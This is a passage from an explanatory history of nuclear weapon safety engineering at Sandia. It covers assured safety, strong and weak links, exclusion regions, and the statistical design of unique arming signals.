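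A passive safeguard works during an accident without detecting it, making a decision or drawing power. A component that heat destroys can work this way, but a circuit that senses heat and then opens a switch needs a working sensor, a working power supply and enough time.

Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) warned that weapons were becoming more interconnected, so more of their parts affected safety through their links to critical circuits. Engineers had to analyze each of those parts under accident conditions that nobody could define precisely. Designers could avoid much of this work by making safety depend on a few parts in a small region of the weapon and controlling the characteristics of those parts.

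The 1972 concept requires the weapon to stay safe even if premature arming signals have already reached the edge of the protected region. Engineers can then assume that everything outside the region has failed in the worst way, so they don't need to trace the failure paths that made HOTPOINT unmanageable. The safety argument also doesn't rely on failures that may happen to help in a real accident, such as a battery burning out or a cable breaking in the right place.

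Sandia Laboratories also held that the electrical system only needed to meet a safety requirement matching the one for the nuclear package and its explosive, because a weapon can be no safer overall than that package allows. Once stray electricity poses much less risk than a one-point detonation, further electrical barriers add little safety.

### Where probability comes back

Assured safety greatly reduces how much engineers have to estimate, but they still need probability to argue that a weapon is safe. The Walske limits are still requirements, and Weaver describes how engineers claim to meet them by giving each safety subsystem a level of assurance and multiplying the levels. This calculation is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

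Deciding which accidents count also requires a judgement of probability. The Energy Department's later version of the criteria, which Donnell quotes, applies the one-in-a-million limit to each "credible" accident. Somebody has to decide whether a combination of fire, impact and electrical fault is too unlikely to be credible, and that decision is an estimate even if nobody writes down a number.

The most serious difficulty is the word "predictable". Donnell defines it as certain to happen on the basis of knowledge and experience, which must concern attributes that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify. But knowing the physics of a material is not enough to predict how a finished weapon will behave. The factory may have used the wrong alloy, which would melt at a different temperature. A part may corrode or become brittle during 30 years in service. Even if a barrier is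 as strong as the drawings require, energy may get around it by a route the designers overlooked.

Sandia's answer is to control the few parts that safety depends on. Designers mark each safety-critical feature with an S inside a pentagon. Marked features get tighter control of design changes and extra checks on materials and manufacturing. Throughout the weapon's life, engineers also take samples from the stockpile and test them, some to destruction.

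Sampling is much better at finding common defects than rare ones. If ageing has damaged half of all units, a random sample of five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one damaged unit. If a manufacturing error affects one unit in 100,000, a programme that tests 20 units a year for 30 years will almost certainly miss it. Sampling can therefore support the claim that a type of part has not deteriorated as a whole, but it cannot show that every individual part is sound.

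Shared flaws put every weapon of a type at risk, but a few well-chosen tests can expose them. During the research on charred circuit boards, Stevens's engineers passed very high currents through the grounding circuit of a board from the W72, a warhead that had just entered production. Charring and splattered metal created new conductive paths between the board's circuits. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the approximately five warheads already built, then added fuses to keep such currents from flowing. The test did not provide a failure rate, but it revealed a mechanism that the designers could remove.

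Sandia relies mainly on reviewers to find what the designers missed. The designers alone have to prove that the weapon is safe, while colleagues and independent assessors, some from outside the laboratory, challenge the proof from early in the project. Donnell acknowledges that some aspects of every design fall short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies. Reviewers can also share the designers' blind spots, particularly if they trained in the same laboratory, and their skills can fade. Weaver reports that the laboratories lost much experience after new weapon design stopped in the early 1990s, so engineers who began refurbishing a submarine warhead in the 2000s had to rediscover the reasons for earlier choices. Weaver also expects that future accidents or studies may reveal manufacturing flaws, unforeseen side effects of design choices, or possible accidents that experts had dismissed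 as infeasible.

So "assured" is best understood as describing the quality of the argument. The argument depends on fewer assumptions than a fault tree for the whole weapon, and engineers can examine each one directly. The result is still not a measured probability of one in a million.

### What probabilistic analysis still contributes

Fault trees remained useful after Sandia stopped trusting the overall probabilities calculated from them. Stevens encouraged engineers to draw them to set out a system's logic, and even to assign probabilities to see whether a safety argument had a chance of succeeding. Donnell describes designers using them to find single faults, and occasionally pairs of faults, that could defeat a safeguard. The parts involved then receive the stricter controls. This use depends on the tree's structure, so it works even if the probability estimates are poor, though a missing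 branch is still a problem.

Probability estimates are also necessary for questions that go beyond the weapon's design. The limit for abnormal environments assumes that an accident has happened, so designers cannot excuse a weak safeguard on the ground that crashes are rare. But the limit also leaves out how often accidents happen, so it does not measure the total risk. Suppose that one accident a year exposes four weapons, each exactly at the limit. The yearly probability of a nuclear detonation is then about four in a million. Halving the number of accidents would halve that risk without any change to the weapons, and deciding which operations to change first requires an estimate of accident rates.

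In 1969, while Stevens was keeping probability estimates out of weapon design, he proposed that the Atomic Energy Commission model the risk of each of its operations with nuclear weapons and spend money where the models showed the greatest need. The method later became known as probabilistic risk assessment, and analysts applied it to nuclear reactors in the mid-1970s. Stevens and two colleagues used a version of it in a study of weapon transport from 1973 to 1977. In the same decade, a group evaluating transport hazards found that aircraft crashes were the main threat, and the government suspended air shipments of its plutonium-bearing weapons and test devices. Such a decision requires only a reliable ranking of the risks, which is much easier to obtain than a trustworthy estimate of a probability as low as 10^-6.

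The dispute resumed in 1994, when a working group led from the Department of Energy circulated a draft report on weapon safety. According to Stevens, the group wanted to replace Sandia's reliance on first principles and independent assessment with techniques from the nuclear power industry. Stevens, by then a consultant, called the draft a "blatant end-run" around the established process. He feared that analysts would concentrate on producing figures they could defend to outside reviewers and neglect the judgement of engineers who knew the hardware well. He also objected to the draft's statement that quantitative risk assessment was relatively new to nuclear weapons, and compiled a history of its use there from 1955 onwards.

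Stevens was defending a system he had helped create, and he acknowledged that others at Sandia valued the technique more highly. They also had good reason to, because an explicit estimate shows outsiders which assumptions matter and lets them substitute their own, whereas an expert's confidence that a part is "predictable" can be hard to question. But a numerical model can give false confidence if it omits an important failure path, and the stove circuit had shown that there could be many.

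Current practice combines the two approaches. According to Weaver, engineers simulate how weapons respond to mechanical, thermal and electrical damage. They use physical tests to calibrate the simulations and to study combinations of damage that computers cannot model accurately. They still depend on the passive safeguards for accidents that the simulations and tests don't cover.

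## Isolation and inoperability: barriers that hold until the weapon can no longer work

No barrier can survive every accident, and a part that fails safely when it melts gives no protection in an accident that doesn't get hot enough to melt it. Sandia's designers therefore combine isolation with inoperability, and Donnell writes that assured safety always relies on both. Isolation protects the weapon while it could still detonate. By the time an accident is severe enough to destroy the barriers, an essential part has permanently failed, so the weapon can no longer work.

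### The exclusion region

Isolation is the predictable separation of a weapon's critical parts from energy that could set them off. Much of what earlier designers relied on does not meet this definition. According to Plummer and Greenwood, engineers in the 1950s left generous gaps between circuit paths and kept critical cables apart. Those gaps lasted only as long as nothing bent, melted or charred. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) explains that a thin layer of insulation between two wires does not count as predictable separation either, because vibration in ordinary service can damage it.

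Designers now put the detonation-critical components inside an exclusion region, a volume enclosed by barriers. The barriers must block every form of energy at any level that could cause a nuclear yield above the four-pound threshold. Much of the barrier is ordinary metalwork. In Wolfgang's simplified diagram of a warhead, for example, the inside of the outer shell serves as the electrical barrier. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) lists other ways to isolate a part, including distance, a sealed container and a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that keeps out electric fields. Designers can also divert energy, for instance with a lightning arrestor that gives the current an easier path away from the protected parts.

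Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe, but the weapon would never work. Some energy has to get in when the president has authorised the weapon's use. The barrier therefore needs one intended opening, which is filled by a device called the strong link. The strong link lets the firing energy through easily when enabled, but in its safe position it is part of the barrier and has to withstand the same fire, crushing and lightning as the metal around it.

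### Inside a strong link

A strong link has four main elements. A driver, usually a motor or a solenoid (an electromagnet that pushes or pulls a rod), supplies the movement. A discriminator passes that movement on only if the movement follows the right pattern. An energy control element blocks or transmits the firing energy, and a monitor reports that element's position.

The older ready/safe switches had no discriminator, so anything that ran the motor also closed the circuit. In a strong link, stray power may still run the driver, but the discriminator stops the energy control element from moving.

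Strong links have remained mechanical because engineers can predict how mechanisms will behave. A piece of metal can keep blocking a path without power, while a transistor doing the same job depends on the condition of its circuit board. Sandia's tests had shown that fire damages circuit boards.

The energy control element has changed more than the rest. The first strong links, from the early 1970s, used electrical contacts. A high enough voltage can jump the gap between open contacts, so Sandia later developed a magnetic version. It passes energy through a transformer, but very little gets across until the mechanism moves magnetic pieces into place between its two halves.

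Lawrence Livermore addressed a different weakness, in the cables that must pass from the firing system through the barrier around the explosive to reach the detonators. If an accident exposed those cables, energy could enter them and bypass the strong link. Livermore's detonator strong link holds a small explosive pellet out of line, so a detonator that fires by accident cannot set off the main charge. It still protects the weapon if a crash tears the firing system away from the explosive.

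### Which energy, and how much

No design could meet a requirement to keep all energy out of the exclusion region. Metal conducts heat, shields let through a fraction of an electric field, and the weapon needs some wires from outside to receive its signals.

Designers therefore have to specify which form of energy is dangerous and how much of it the protected parts can tolerate. Suppose a detonator needs a short burst of 100 arbitrary units of energy, and the barrier lets in one unit during the worst credible lightning strike. The barrier is adequate, but it would not be if the detonator needed only half a unit. A designer can improve isolation by improving the barrier or by choosing a part that is harder to set off.

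Sandia's engineers rank the principles differently. Wolfgang calls isolation the "first among equals", with the other principles supporting it. Brewer considers incompatibility dominant, because a designer who does not know what energy the weapon responds to cannot know what to isolate. Both descriptions fit the same hardware, because isolation provides most of the protection but the designer has to identify that energy first.

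Brewer sorts the dangerous energy by its source:

- **Front-door energy** comes from the weapon's own energy stores, or from another internal device that can operate the detonation system.
- **Side-door energy** operates the detonation system from some other source, such as lightning striking a damaged weapon.
- **Back-door energy** sets off the high explosive directly, through heat or shock, and the detonation system plays little or no part.

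Some accidents combine them. Lightning might charge the weapon's own energy stores, which could then operate the detonation system.

Sorting by energy source saves a lot of work because a burned or broken weapon has only a few such sources but an enormous number of possible electrical paths, as Sandia's study of an imaginary stove circuit suggested. If engineers can show that a source will respond safely in an accident, they do not have to trace the paths leading from it.

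Brewer recommends finding the energy sources from the inside out. The analyst starts with the smallest assembly that poses a hazard, which is the explosive around the nuclear material. At this stage only back-door energy matters. Adding the detonation system makes side-door energy possible, and adding the energy stores makes front-door energy possible. The method suits both a weapon on the assembly line and a wrecked weapon that has lost some of its parts.

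Safeguards differ in how many routes to detonation they cover. A common weak link is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Once it has melted, the weapon's own supply cannot fire them. But lightning that reached the detonators directly could fire them without the capacitor, so the barrier around them would still have to hold. Livermore's pellet covers both cases because it sits between the detonators and the main charge and is itself a thermal weak link, though neither it nor the capacitor stops back-door energy.

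### Inoperability that cannot reverse

Inoperability means that a weapon's parts predictably cannot function. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, includes reversible forms, in which the weapon starts in an "off" state that must be changed before use. These are useful, but an accident could also reverse them.

Between 1952 and 1957, designers introduced bombs that carried their removable capsule inside and used a motor-driven screw to insert it. Donnell points out that an accident could have assembled such a weapon by running the motor or damaging the mechanism. Keeping the weapon in its "off" state therefore depended on how well the motor was isolated.

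A weak link has to fail in a way that nothing in the accident can undo. The old heat-sensitive fuses did not meet this standard because their solder could reconnect. A capacitor can do better because it holds charge across thin layers of insulation, and cooling does not restore these layers once they have melted together.

By Sandia's definition, a weak link must also be detonation-critical and fail because of first principles. The designer must make it fail at a lower stress than the strong link or the barrier, and should ideally place it next to the strong link so that both are exposed to the same conditions. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must melt long before the steel head does.

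Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, call "weak link failure" an oxymoron because the component performs its safety function when it fails. It does so passively, although Brewer warns that passive parts can still break.

The always/never requirement limits how weak the weak link can be. In Donnell's 2011 illustration, the weak link, a capacitor, fails at 300 degrees Fahrenheit (149 Celsius) and the strong link at 1,100 (593 Celsius). The Department of Defense's example of a hot normal environment is 155 degrees Fahrenheit (68 Celsius). The gap between 155 and 300 protects reliability by keeping the capacitor working in ordinary heat, and the gap between 300 and 1,100 protects safety. A capacitor that failed at a lower temperature would widen the safety gap but make duds more likely.

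### A fire, step by step

Wolfgang calls the contest between the two failures the "thermal race" and asks which melts first in a fire, an ice cream bar or a steel combination lock. Some invented numbers show when the weak link clearly fails first. In this example, the weak link fails at 150 degrees Celsius and the strong link at 600, and both start at 20 degrees and heat up steadily. The margin in the table is the strong link's failure time minus the weak link's, a measure that Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry use in *Margins associated with loss of assured safety for systems*.

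| Invented fire | Weak link heats by | Strong link heats by | Weak link fails after | Strong link fails after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even heating | 30° a minute | 30° a minute | 4.3 minutes | 19.3 minutes | +15.0 minutes |
| Even heating, twice as fast | 60° a minute | 60° a minute | 2.2 minutes | 9.7 minutes | +7.5 minutes |
| Flames on the strong link's side | 10° a minute | 60° a minute | 13.0 minutes | 9.7 minutes | −3.3 minutes |

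In the first fire, the strong link keeps energy out for the first 4.3 minutes, while the weapon could still work. Then the weak link fails, and the weapon can no longer work. The strong link holds for another 15 minutes, so by the time it fails, it no longer matters whether energy gets through. In the second fire, the links fail in the same order but in half the time.

This is why the weapon stays safe without designers having to predict how hot a fire will get. If the fire peaks at 100 degrees, neither part fails and the barrier is intact. At 300 degrees, the weak link fails and disables the weapon while the barrier holds. At 1,000 degrees, both parts fail, but the weak link fails first, so the weapon is already disabled when the barrier fails.

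Without a weak link, fires of medium severity would be the designer's main worry. Donnell notes that a very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous one. A fire that consumes the whole weapon also destroys its ability to detonate. The danger is a fire that breaches the barrier but leaves the rest of the weapon working, and nobody can be sure in advance which fires would do that. A weak link is meant to ensure that no fire has this effect.

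The third fire shows how this can go wrong. The flames heat the strong link six times as fast as the weak link, and for 3.3 minutes the barrier has failed while the weapon can still work. With these failure temperatures, the order stays safe as long as

(strong link's heating rate) ÷ (weak link's heating rate) < (600 − 20) ÷ (150 − 20) ≈ 4.5.

The limit depends on how evenly the fire heats the two parts, not on how intense the fire is. Designers have some control over how evenly the parts heat because they choose where to place them.

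Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of strong links, the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could compromise the strong link before the capacitor had failed irreversibly. A crash can also break the weapon in two, and if only one piece lies in the fire, a weak link in the other piece stays cool. Designers can address both problems by putting the strong and weak links in one assembly, or by making one component do both jobs, as Livermore did with its pellet.

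If the failures occur in the wrong order, the weapon does not necessarily detonate. For it to detonate, energy of the right kind still has to be present, get past the damaged strong link and arrive before the weak link fails. Helton and colleagues call the wrong order a "loss of assured safety" because the weapon may well remain safe, but its design no longer ensures that it will.

### The probability of the wrong order

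No two manufactured parts fail at exactly the same temperature, so the order of failure also depends on which parts a particular weapon contains. Helton and colleagues worked out how to calculate the probability that the strong link fails first. In their simplest example, which uses deliberately crude figures, the weak link is equally likely to fail at any temperature from 200 to 600 degrees Celsius, and the strong link at any from 500 to 1,000. Both start at 100 degrees. The weak link heats by 2 degrees a minute and the strong link by 2.1.

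If *W* and *S* are the two failure temperatures, the strong link fails first when

(*S* − 100) ÷ 2.1 < (*W* − 100) ÷ 2, which simplifies to *S* < 1.05*W* − 5.

On a graph of all possible pairs of temperatures, these failures form a small triangle. Its base runs from 481 to 600 degrees on the weak link axis, and its height from 500 to 625 degrees on the strong link axis. Its area is half of 119 × 125, or about 7,440. The whole graph's area is 400 × 500, or 200,000, so the probability of such a failure is about 3.7 per cent.

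Heating both parts at the same rate would reduce this to 2.5 per cent, so a difference of only 5 per cent in the heating rates raises the risk by about half. The example is far worse than any acceptable design because its two temperature ranges overlap. If the ranges were well apart, as in Donnell's illustration, this calculation would give a probability of zero for evenly heated parts. The remaining risk would come from unusual units, such as a capacitor made from the wrong material, and a calculation based on typical parts is little help in estimating that risk.

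With several links, the result also depends on how the designer connects them. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2018), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems*, check their software with an unrealistic case in which every link has identical properties, so all orders of failure are equally likely. Two weak links and two strong links can fail in six different orders. If the weapon needs both weak links to work and energy has to pass both strong links, the only unsafe order is the one in which both strong links fail before either weak link, so the risk is one in six. If instead losing one strong link lets energy through and the weapon needs only one weak link to work, five of the six orders are unsafe, and the same parts carry a risk of five in six.

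### Crushing and electrical accidents

If a truck rolls over and crushes a weapon without starting a fire, a thermal weak link, such as a capacitor that melts, won't disable the weapon. In that case, either the isolation has to last through the whole accident or the designer has to include a part that fails under mechanical stress. Brewer's list of ways to achieve inoperability includes mechanical fracture, in which a necessary part shatters.

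The same logic applies to force as to fire. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the necessary part shatters under a load of 20 tonnes and the barrier gives way at 100. A load that rises slowly and presses on both will disable the weapon before it breaks the barrier. But force is often more local than heat, so a steel beam can puncture the barrier and miss the brittle part. The part must also survive rough handling and, in a missile warhead, the launch, so the designer cannot make it very fragile.

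Impact can also change a part's position without breaking it. In Brewer's example, the same shock shatters one switch and moves another to its closed position. The undamaged switch may be the more dangerous one. A strong link therefore has to stay intact and in its safe position.

In an electrical accident, only isolation keeps the weapon safe. Wolfgang describes a transport accident in which a power line falls on a warhead. Nothing melts, so the weak link remains intact and the weapon could still work, but the strong links keep the current out. If a fuel fire then starts, the strong links will eventually weaken, and the weak link has to fail before they do.

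### What designers still have to assume

Weak links spare engineers from predicting a fire's peak temperature, but the argument still depends on several assumptions about the weapon and the accident.

One assumption is that the parts fail as soon as they reach their failure temperatures. Helton and colleagues (2018) study links that degrade before they fail. The margin grows if the strong link fails late and shrinks if the weak link does. Suppose the hypothetical weak link keeps working for five minutes after it reaches 150 degrees. In the first fire, the margin falls from 15 minutes to ten, which is still safe. But in an even fire four times as intense, the strong link would fail after 4.8 minutes, before the weak link, which would fail after 6.1. With a fixed delay, safety again depends on the fire's intensity, so engineers have to show that the weak link stops working almost as soon as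 it reaches its failure temperature.

Earlier damage can also reduce the margin. If a crash cracks the strong link so that it holds only up to 250 degrees, the tolerable ratio of heating rates falls from 4.5 to about 1.8. A fire that the undamaged weapon could easily tolerate might then make the strong link fail before the weak link. Brewer describes a combination of heat and crushing that ruptures two barriers in the same way. Designers use several safety subsystems partly because of such cases.

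Ageing can have a similar effect over decades. Helton and colleagues mention a break in a protective boundary that lets corrosion begin, and a fracture that causes no trouble until a later stress. Either could weaken a strong link. Ageing can also make a weak link too strong. If the capacitor's material changed so that it failed at 200 degrees instead of 150, the tolerable ratio would fall from 4.5 to 3.2. Routine reliability tests could easily miss this change because the capacitor would still work. To find it, engineers have to heat old capacitors until they fail.

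Brewer distinguishes three degrees of safety that allow for these uncertainties. In the ideal design, physics and chemistry guarantee the right order of failure at every level of every relevant environment. Assured safety requires the right order up to specified levels, predictably enough to support the claim. Asserted safety describes, with any exceptions noted, the weapon the laboratory actually builds after balancing safety against reliability, security and cost. Brewer expects asserted safety to change as weapons age and engineers learn more.

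### Plutonium dispersal

A weapon can fully satisfy the 3I principles and still scatter plutonium the way the bombs at Palomares did, because an impact that sets off the explosive is back-door energy, which bypasses the firing system.

Insensitive high explosive is the main remedy. A fire, a bullet or a crash is very unlikely to detonate it, but a properly designed detonation system still can. In Brewer's terms, the explosive itself is incompatible with the heat and shock of an accident, which fits the first step of the Sandia design process. The explosive can still burn, and smoke can carry plutonium away, so some weapons also have a heat-resistant shell around the plutonium.

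Insensitive explosive also reduces the chance of a nuclear yield because it makes an accidental detonation much less likely, although the one-point safety limit stays the same. It should reduce the danger of an accident that sets off the explosive at several points at once, too.

Insensitive explosive releases less energy for its weight than conventional explosive, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier or larger, which matters most for missiles.

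Changing the explosive in an existing warhead is also much harder than adding a better switch, because the explosive is part of the nuclear package. Plummer and Greenwood report that after underground testing ended, Los Alamos and Livermore declined to certify new weapons with substantial changes to that package. The laboratories therefore stopped developing another safety measure, a paste explosive. Direct optical initiation, which fires the detonators with light instead of electricity, remained under study as an upgrade for older weapons. Donnell thought in 2011 that the laboratories could probably certify it without underground tests.

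## Incompatibility: a signal that accidents do not produce

A strong link has to block energy during a crash or fire but let it through when the president has authorised the weapon's use. Brewer defines incompatibility, the principle that separates these two cases, as the use of energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". The weapon should respond only to an input that people can easily supply on purpose and that accidents almost never produce.

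### Energy and information

Designers can apply the principle to energy by choosing parts, such as insensitive explosive and detonators fired by light, that barely respond to the kinds of energy found in accidents. Brewer describes intended use as a combination of human intent, the correct time and place, and compatible energy. An ideal weapon would respond only to that combination. Isolation and inoperability protect the parts that designers cannot make this selective.

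An accident could operate a switch that needs only ordinary electricity, because a damaged aircraft can supply plenty of it. Designers therefore make the switch require information as well, in the form of a specific pattern of pulses. An accident might well produce every kind of pulse in the pattern, but it is very unlikely to produce them all in the right order.

### From a voltage to a pattern

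The older ready/safe switches lacked this protection. A stray 28 volts could arm many of them, and Plummer and Greenwood note that a fire can supply this voltage relatively easily. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, considered it impractical to isolate a switch's control wires from electrical sources in an accident.

A strong link can run on the same 28 volts, but it needs a series of pulses of two kinds, such as short and long, in one particular order. Engineers call this series the unique signal. Each pulse is an "event", labelled A or B, and a modern signal has 24 of them. Designers rely entirely on the order of the events and don't try to stop an accident from producing single ones, since one loose wire could do that.

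Sandia also considered simpler signals. One idea from the early 1970s was the "forbidden format", a waveform that no equipment associated with nuclear weapons used and that every designer would have to avoid in future. Engineers would have had to show that no damaged device anywhere in the weapon system could produce it. They also could not find a waveform that they were sure designers would never want to use.

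Another idea was a switch that responded to two pulses separated by a precise interval. But the intervals between stray pulses depend on the equipment in the aircraft and change whenever somebody modifies it, so nobody could show that the chosen interval was rare. A single coincidence could operate the switch in either design, whereas producing a unique signal by accident would require a coincidence at each of 24 steps.

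### From the operator to the strong link

The signal comes from a person. Spray and Cooper recommend storing the pattern on a separate object, such as a memory key, tape cassette or card, which the operator inserts into a reader only when it is time to use the weapon. The reader then sends the events one at a time. Until the object is inserted, the pattern is isolated from the electronics, so they contain no copy for a fault to release.

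The strong link still needs a pattern to check the signal against, so its designers cut one into steel teeth inside the mechanism. The teeth allow or block movement but do not send pulses, so they can check the signal without generating it.

Spray and Cooper compare the process to a maze in which nobody can turn back. Suppose a pattern begins A, B, B. The first A moves the mechanism forward one position, and the B that follows moves it forward again. If the third event is an A instead of a B, the mechanism enters a dead end and locks in a safe condition. Later pulses cannot move it forward or return it to the start. An input that registers as neither A nor B is a "non-event" and changes nothing.

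Locking after the first wrong event limits an accident to one try. Without this feature, a fault that kept producing pulses might eventually produce the right pattern. A faulty circuit that produced one random 24-event pattern every second for 30 days would make about 2.6 million tries, with about a 14 per cent chance that at least one was correct.

This was a practical problem for an early strong link. Some delivery systems required a way to reverse the decision to arm, so crews had to be able to reset the link remotely. Its designers assumed an electrical fault might operate the switch as fast as possible for 30 days. They gave its signal 47 events, which would reduce the 14 per cent in the example to about 1 in 54 million.

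Lock-up makes it harder to meet the "always" side of the always/never rule, because a transmission error during a real order locks a single-try switch just as an accident would.

The events may pass through long cables and several computers between the reader and the strong link. Engineers need not work out how this equipment behaves in a fire if it handles only one event at a time. Cooper (2002), in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, explains why with an analogy that Spray proposed in the late 1980s. Suppose the command is the word "Albuquerque", sent by telephone, and a crossed line may connect strangers' conversations to the receiver. One of the strangers might easily mention Albuquerque. If the receiver instead requires eleven separate calls, each with one letter, the crossed line has to deliver the right letter eleven times in a row.

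In 1989 Sandia made it policy for digital systems to send each of the 24 events in an intent signal in its own message. The equipment must also treat all the events alike and not number them, because a faulty computer could use the numbers to sort a scrambled set into the correct order.

### Biased sources

Two choices at each of 24 steps give 2^24 possible patterns, or 16,777,216. A source that produced A and B at random with equal probability would match a given pattern about once in 17 million tries.

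Cooper warns against treating this figure as the real risk, because an accident is not a series of fair coin tosses. The arrangement of wires in a cable, the choice of materials and a computer's programming can all make one kind of pulse more likely. Engineers don't know these biases, but Spray and Cooper insist that "unknown" does not mean "random". A good pattern therefore has to be hard to match even for a strongly biased source.

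Suppose that a damaged circuit produces A with probability *p* each time, independently of what came before. The probability that it matches a pattern with *a* As and *b* Bs is

*p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^*b*.

The choice of pattern then makes an enormous difference:

| How often the source produces A | Chance of matching 24 As | Chance of matching a pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 17 million |
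| 70% | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 140 million |
| 90% | 8 in 100 | 3 in 10^13 |

A source that produces A 90 per cent of the time matches the all-A pattern with probability 0.9^24, or about 8 per cent. The same source matches the balanced pattern with probability 0.9^12 × 0.1^12, or about 3 in 10^13.

Balance gives this protection whichever way the source leans. With twelve of each event, the formula becomes [*p*(1 − *p*)]^12. Since

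*p*(1 − *p*) = 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)^2,

the expression in brackets can never exceed 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when *p* is 1/2. The probability of a match is therefore at most (1/4)^12, which is the same 1 in 17 million. Engineers do not need to know the bias, because the worst source of this kind is a fair one.

An unbalanced pattern has no such guarantee. Spray and Cooper give the example of 23 As followed by one B. A fair source matches it once in 17 million tries, but a source that produces A with probability 23/24 matches it about 1.6 per cent of the time.

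### Alternating and repeating sources

The argument for balance assumes that each event is independent of the one before, but in an accident it may not be. A live wire might swing back and forth between two others, one of which produces an A and the other a B, generating ABABAB. An alternating pattern would be balanced, with twelve of each event, but the swinging wire would easily match it.

The opposite tendency is also common, since a process that has started often continues. A source that tends to repeat itself could produce twelve As followed by twelve Bs, which is also a balanced pattern.

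Sandia's remedy is to balance neighbouring pairs of events as well. A pattern of 24 events contains 23 such pairs, each of which is AA, AB, BA or BB. Designers make the four kinds as equal in number as they can, with six each of three kinds and five of the fourth. The next event is then about as likely to differ from the previous one as to repeat it.

This table shows the effect for some hypothetical sources. The first event is equally likely to be A or B, and the third pattern has six AA, six AB, five BA and six BB pairs.

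| Pattern, each with 12 As and 12 Bs | Source that changes 90% of the time | Source that repeats 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A and B alternating | 4 in 100 | 5 in 10^24 |
| 12 As, then 12 Bs | 5 in 10^23 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Balanced pairs | 2 in 10^13 | 1 in 10^12 |

The first two patterns are very safe against one source and dangerously weak against the other. The third is safe against both.

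Spray and Cooper also calculate the worst case for any source whose next event depends only on the last one. It is a source whose tendencies match the pattern's own frequencies. In the balanced pattern, six of the twelve As with an event after them lead to another A and six lead to a B. Of the eleven such Bs, six lead to another B and five to an A. Once the first event is right, the greatest possible chance of matching the rest is

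(6/12)^6 × (6/12)^6 × (6/11)^6 × (5/11)^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-7,

or about 1 in 8 million. For the alternating pattern, the same calculation gives a probability of 1.

This kind of dependence also explains why the signal uses only two kinds of event. It makes a short series of choices among several kinds easier to produce by accident than a long series of choices between two. Cooper compares ABCD, which has four events of four kinds, with ABBBABAA, which has eight events of two kinds. A fair source has a 1 in 256 chance of matching either pattern. But if a source follows A with B, B with C and C with D, its chance of producing ABCD is 1 in 4, because only the first event is uncertain. The source of this kind most likely to produce ABBBABAA has only a 1 in 216 chance of doing so.

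### What the calculations leave out

A source's next event may depend on more than the last one. The pattern ABBAABBAABBA... has balanced events and balanced pairs, but it repeats the same four events. Balancing groups of three or more would quickly become impractical with only 24 events, so Sandia adds other rules. No event may occur more than four times in a row, and the runs of As should differ in length from the runs of Bs. Designers also avoid long sections that recur in the same order, in reverse, or with A and B swapped.

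According to Cooper, these rules allow only several dozen of the 16.8 million possible patterns through the first screening, and fewer than two dozen are different enough from one another to be used in weapons.

Even a pattern that passes the statistical tests can be a bad choice. Cooper describes one that looks as random as the patterns in service. It differs in only one place from the output of a simple circuit that engineers commonly use to generate random-looking numbers, and damage could plausibly create or connect such a circuit. Cooper's colleague Curt Mueller compared relying on the tests alone to killing three cockroaches on the kitchen floor and assuming the house had no others. Experienced reviewers can therefore reject a pattern simply because it makes them uncomfortable.

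No fixed pattern can be immune to every source. Cooper shows that three ordinary oscillations, added together and sampled 24 times, can reproduce one of the real signals exactly. The oscillations were chosen to do this, so the example is weak evidence of how often an accident would. But it does show that a carefully designed pattern is not enough by itself, which is one reason Sandia also insists on sending each event separately.

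Using 24 events leaves a margin for such surprises. Sandia wants each of a weapon's safety subsystems to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents, and wants the signal to contribute very little to that figure. With a fair source, ten events would be just enough to reach one in 1,000. With 24, the worst-case probability under simple dependence is about 8,000 times lower than the target. To allow for more complicated dependence, Cooper uses a pessimistic limit of about 1 in 40,000, which is still well below the target. Spray and Cooper acknowledge that the signal's length rests partly on engineering judgement.

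### Why a unique signal is not a password

Plummer and Greenwood compare the strong link to a combination lock. The mechanisms are similar, but the comparison is misleading about the purpose. A password has to keep out people who want to get in, so it must be secret, and its owner must be able to change it if somebody learns it. A unique signal protects against fires, short circuits and honest mistakes, which can't exploit knowledge of the pattern, so the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified.

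Publishing the pattern doesn't make a short circuit any more likely to produce it. Likewise, encrypting the signal adds no protection against accidents, although a weapon system may encrypt its communications for security. Because the pattern isn't secret, it won't stop an intruder who can send it. Use control, including the coded locks, is meant to do that.

Passwords and safety signals also call for different patterns. Someone picking a password might reasonably choose at random from all 16.8 million possibilities. The result could be ABABAB and so on, which would be one of the worst patterns for a safety signal, even though an intruder may be no more likely to guess it than any other if the choice was random.

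The operator's console must also prevent mistakes. Spray and Cooper want a visible seal and a mechanical guard, so that nobody can send the signal by leaning on a button. These features are meant to stop what they call a "friendly fiddler".

### Keeping the pattern away from the strong link

The calculations assume that an accident has to create the whole pattern from nothing. If the electronics already contain a copy, one fault might be enough to send it, and the need for 24 separate coincidences no longer protects the weapon. To find hidden copies, Spray and Cooper suggest asking which parts engineers would have to change if they adopted a different pattern. Apart from the operator's key and the strong link, any part on that list contains some information about the pattern.

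Equipment that generates the pattern from a shorter code has the same weakness. In one design, the crew entered the 47-event signal with eight keystrokes. Each keystroke stood for a run of identical events, and downstream electronics expanded the code into the full signal, so an accident only had to reproduce the eight keystrokes.

The design's analysts calculated the chance of this as 1 in 4 billion by assuming that all 16 keys were equally likely every time. When Cooper considered only the seven keys that the code used and assumed modest tendencies for one key to follow another, the chance rose to about 4 in 1,000. Cooper doesn't regard that figure as certain either, but a change of seven orders of magnitude shows how unreliable the original figure was.

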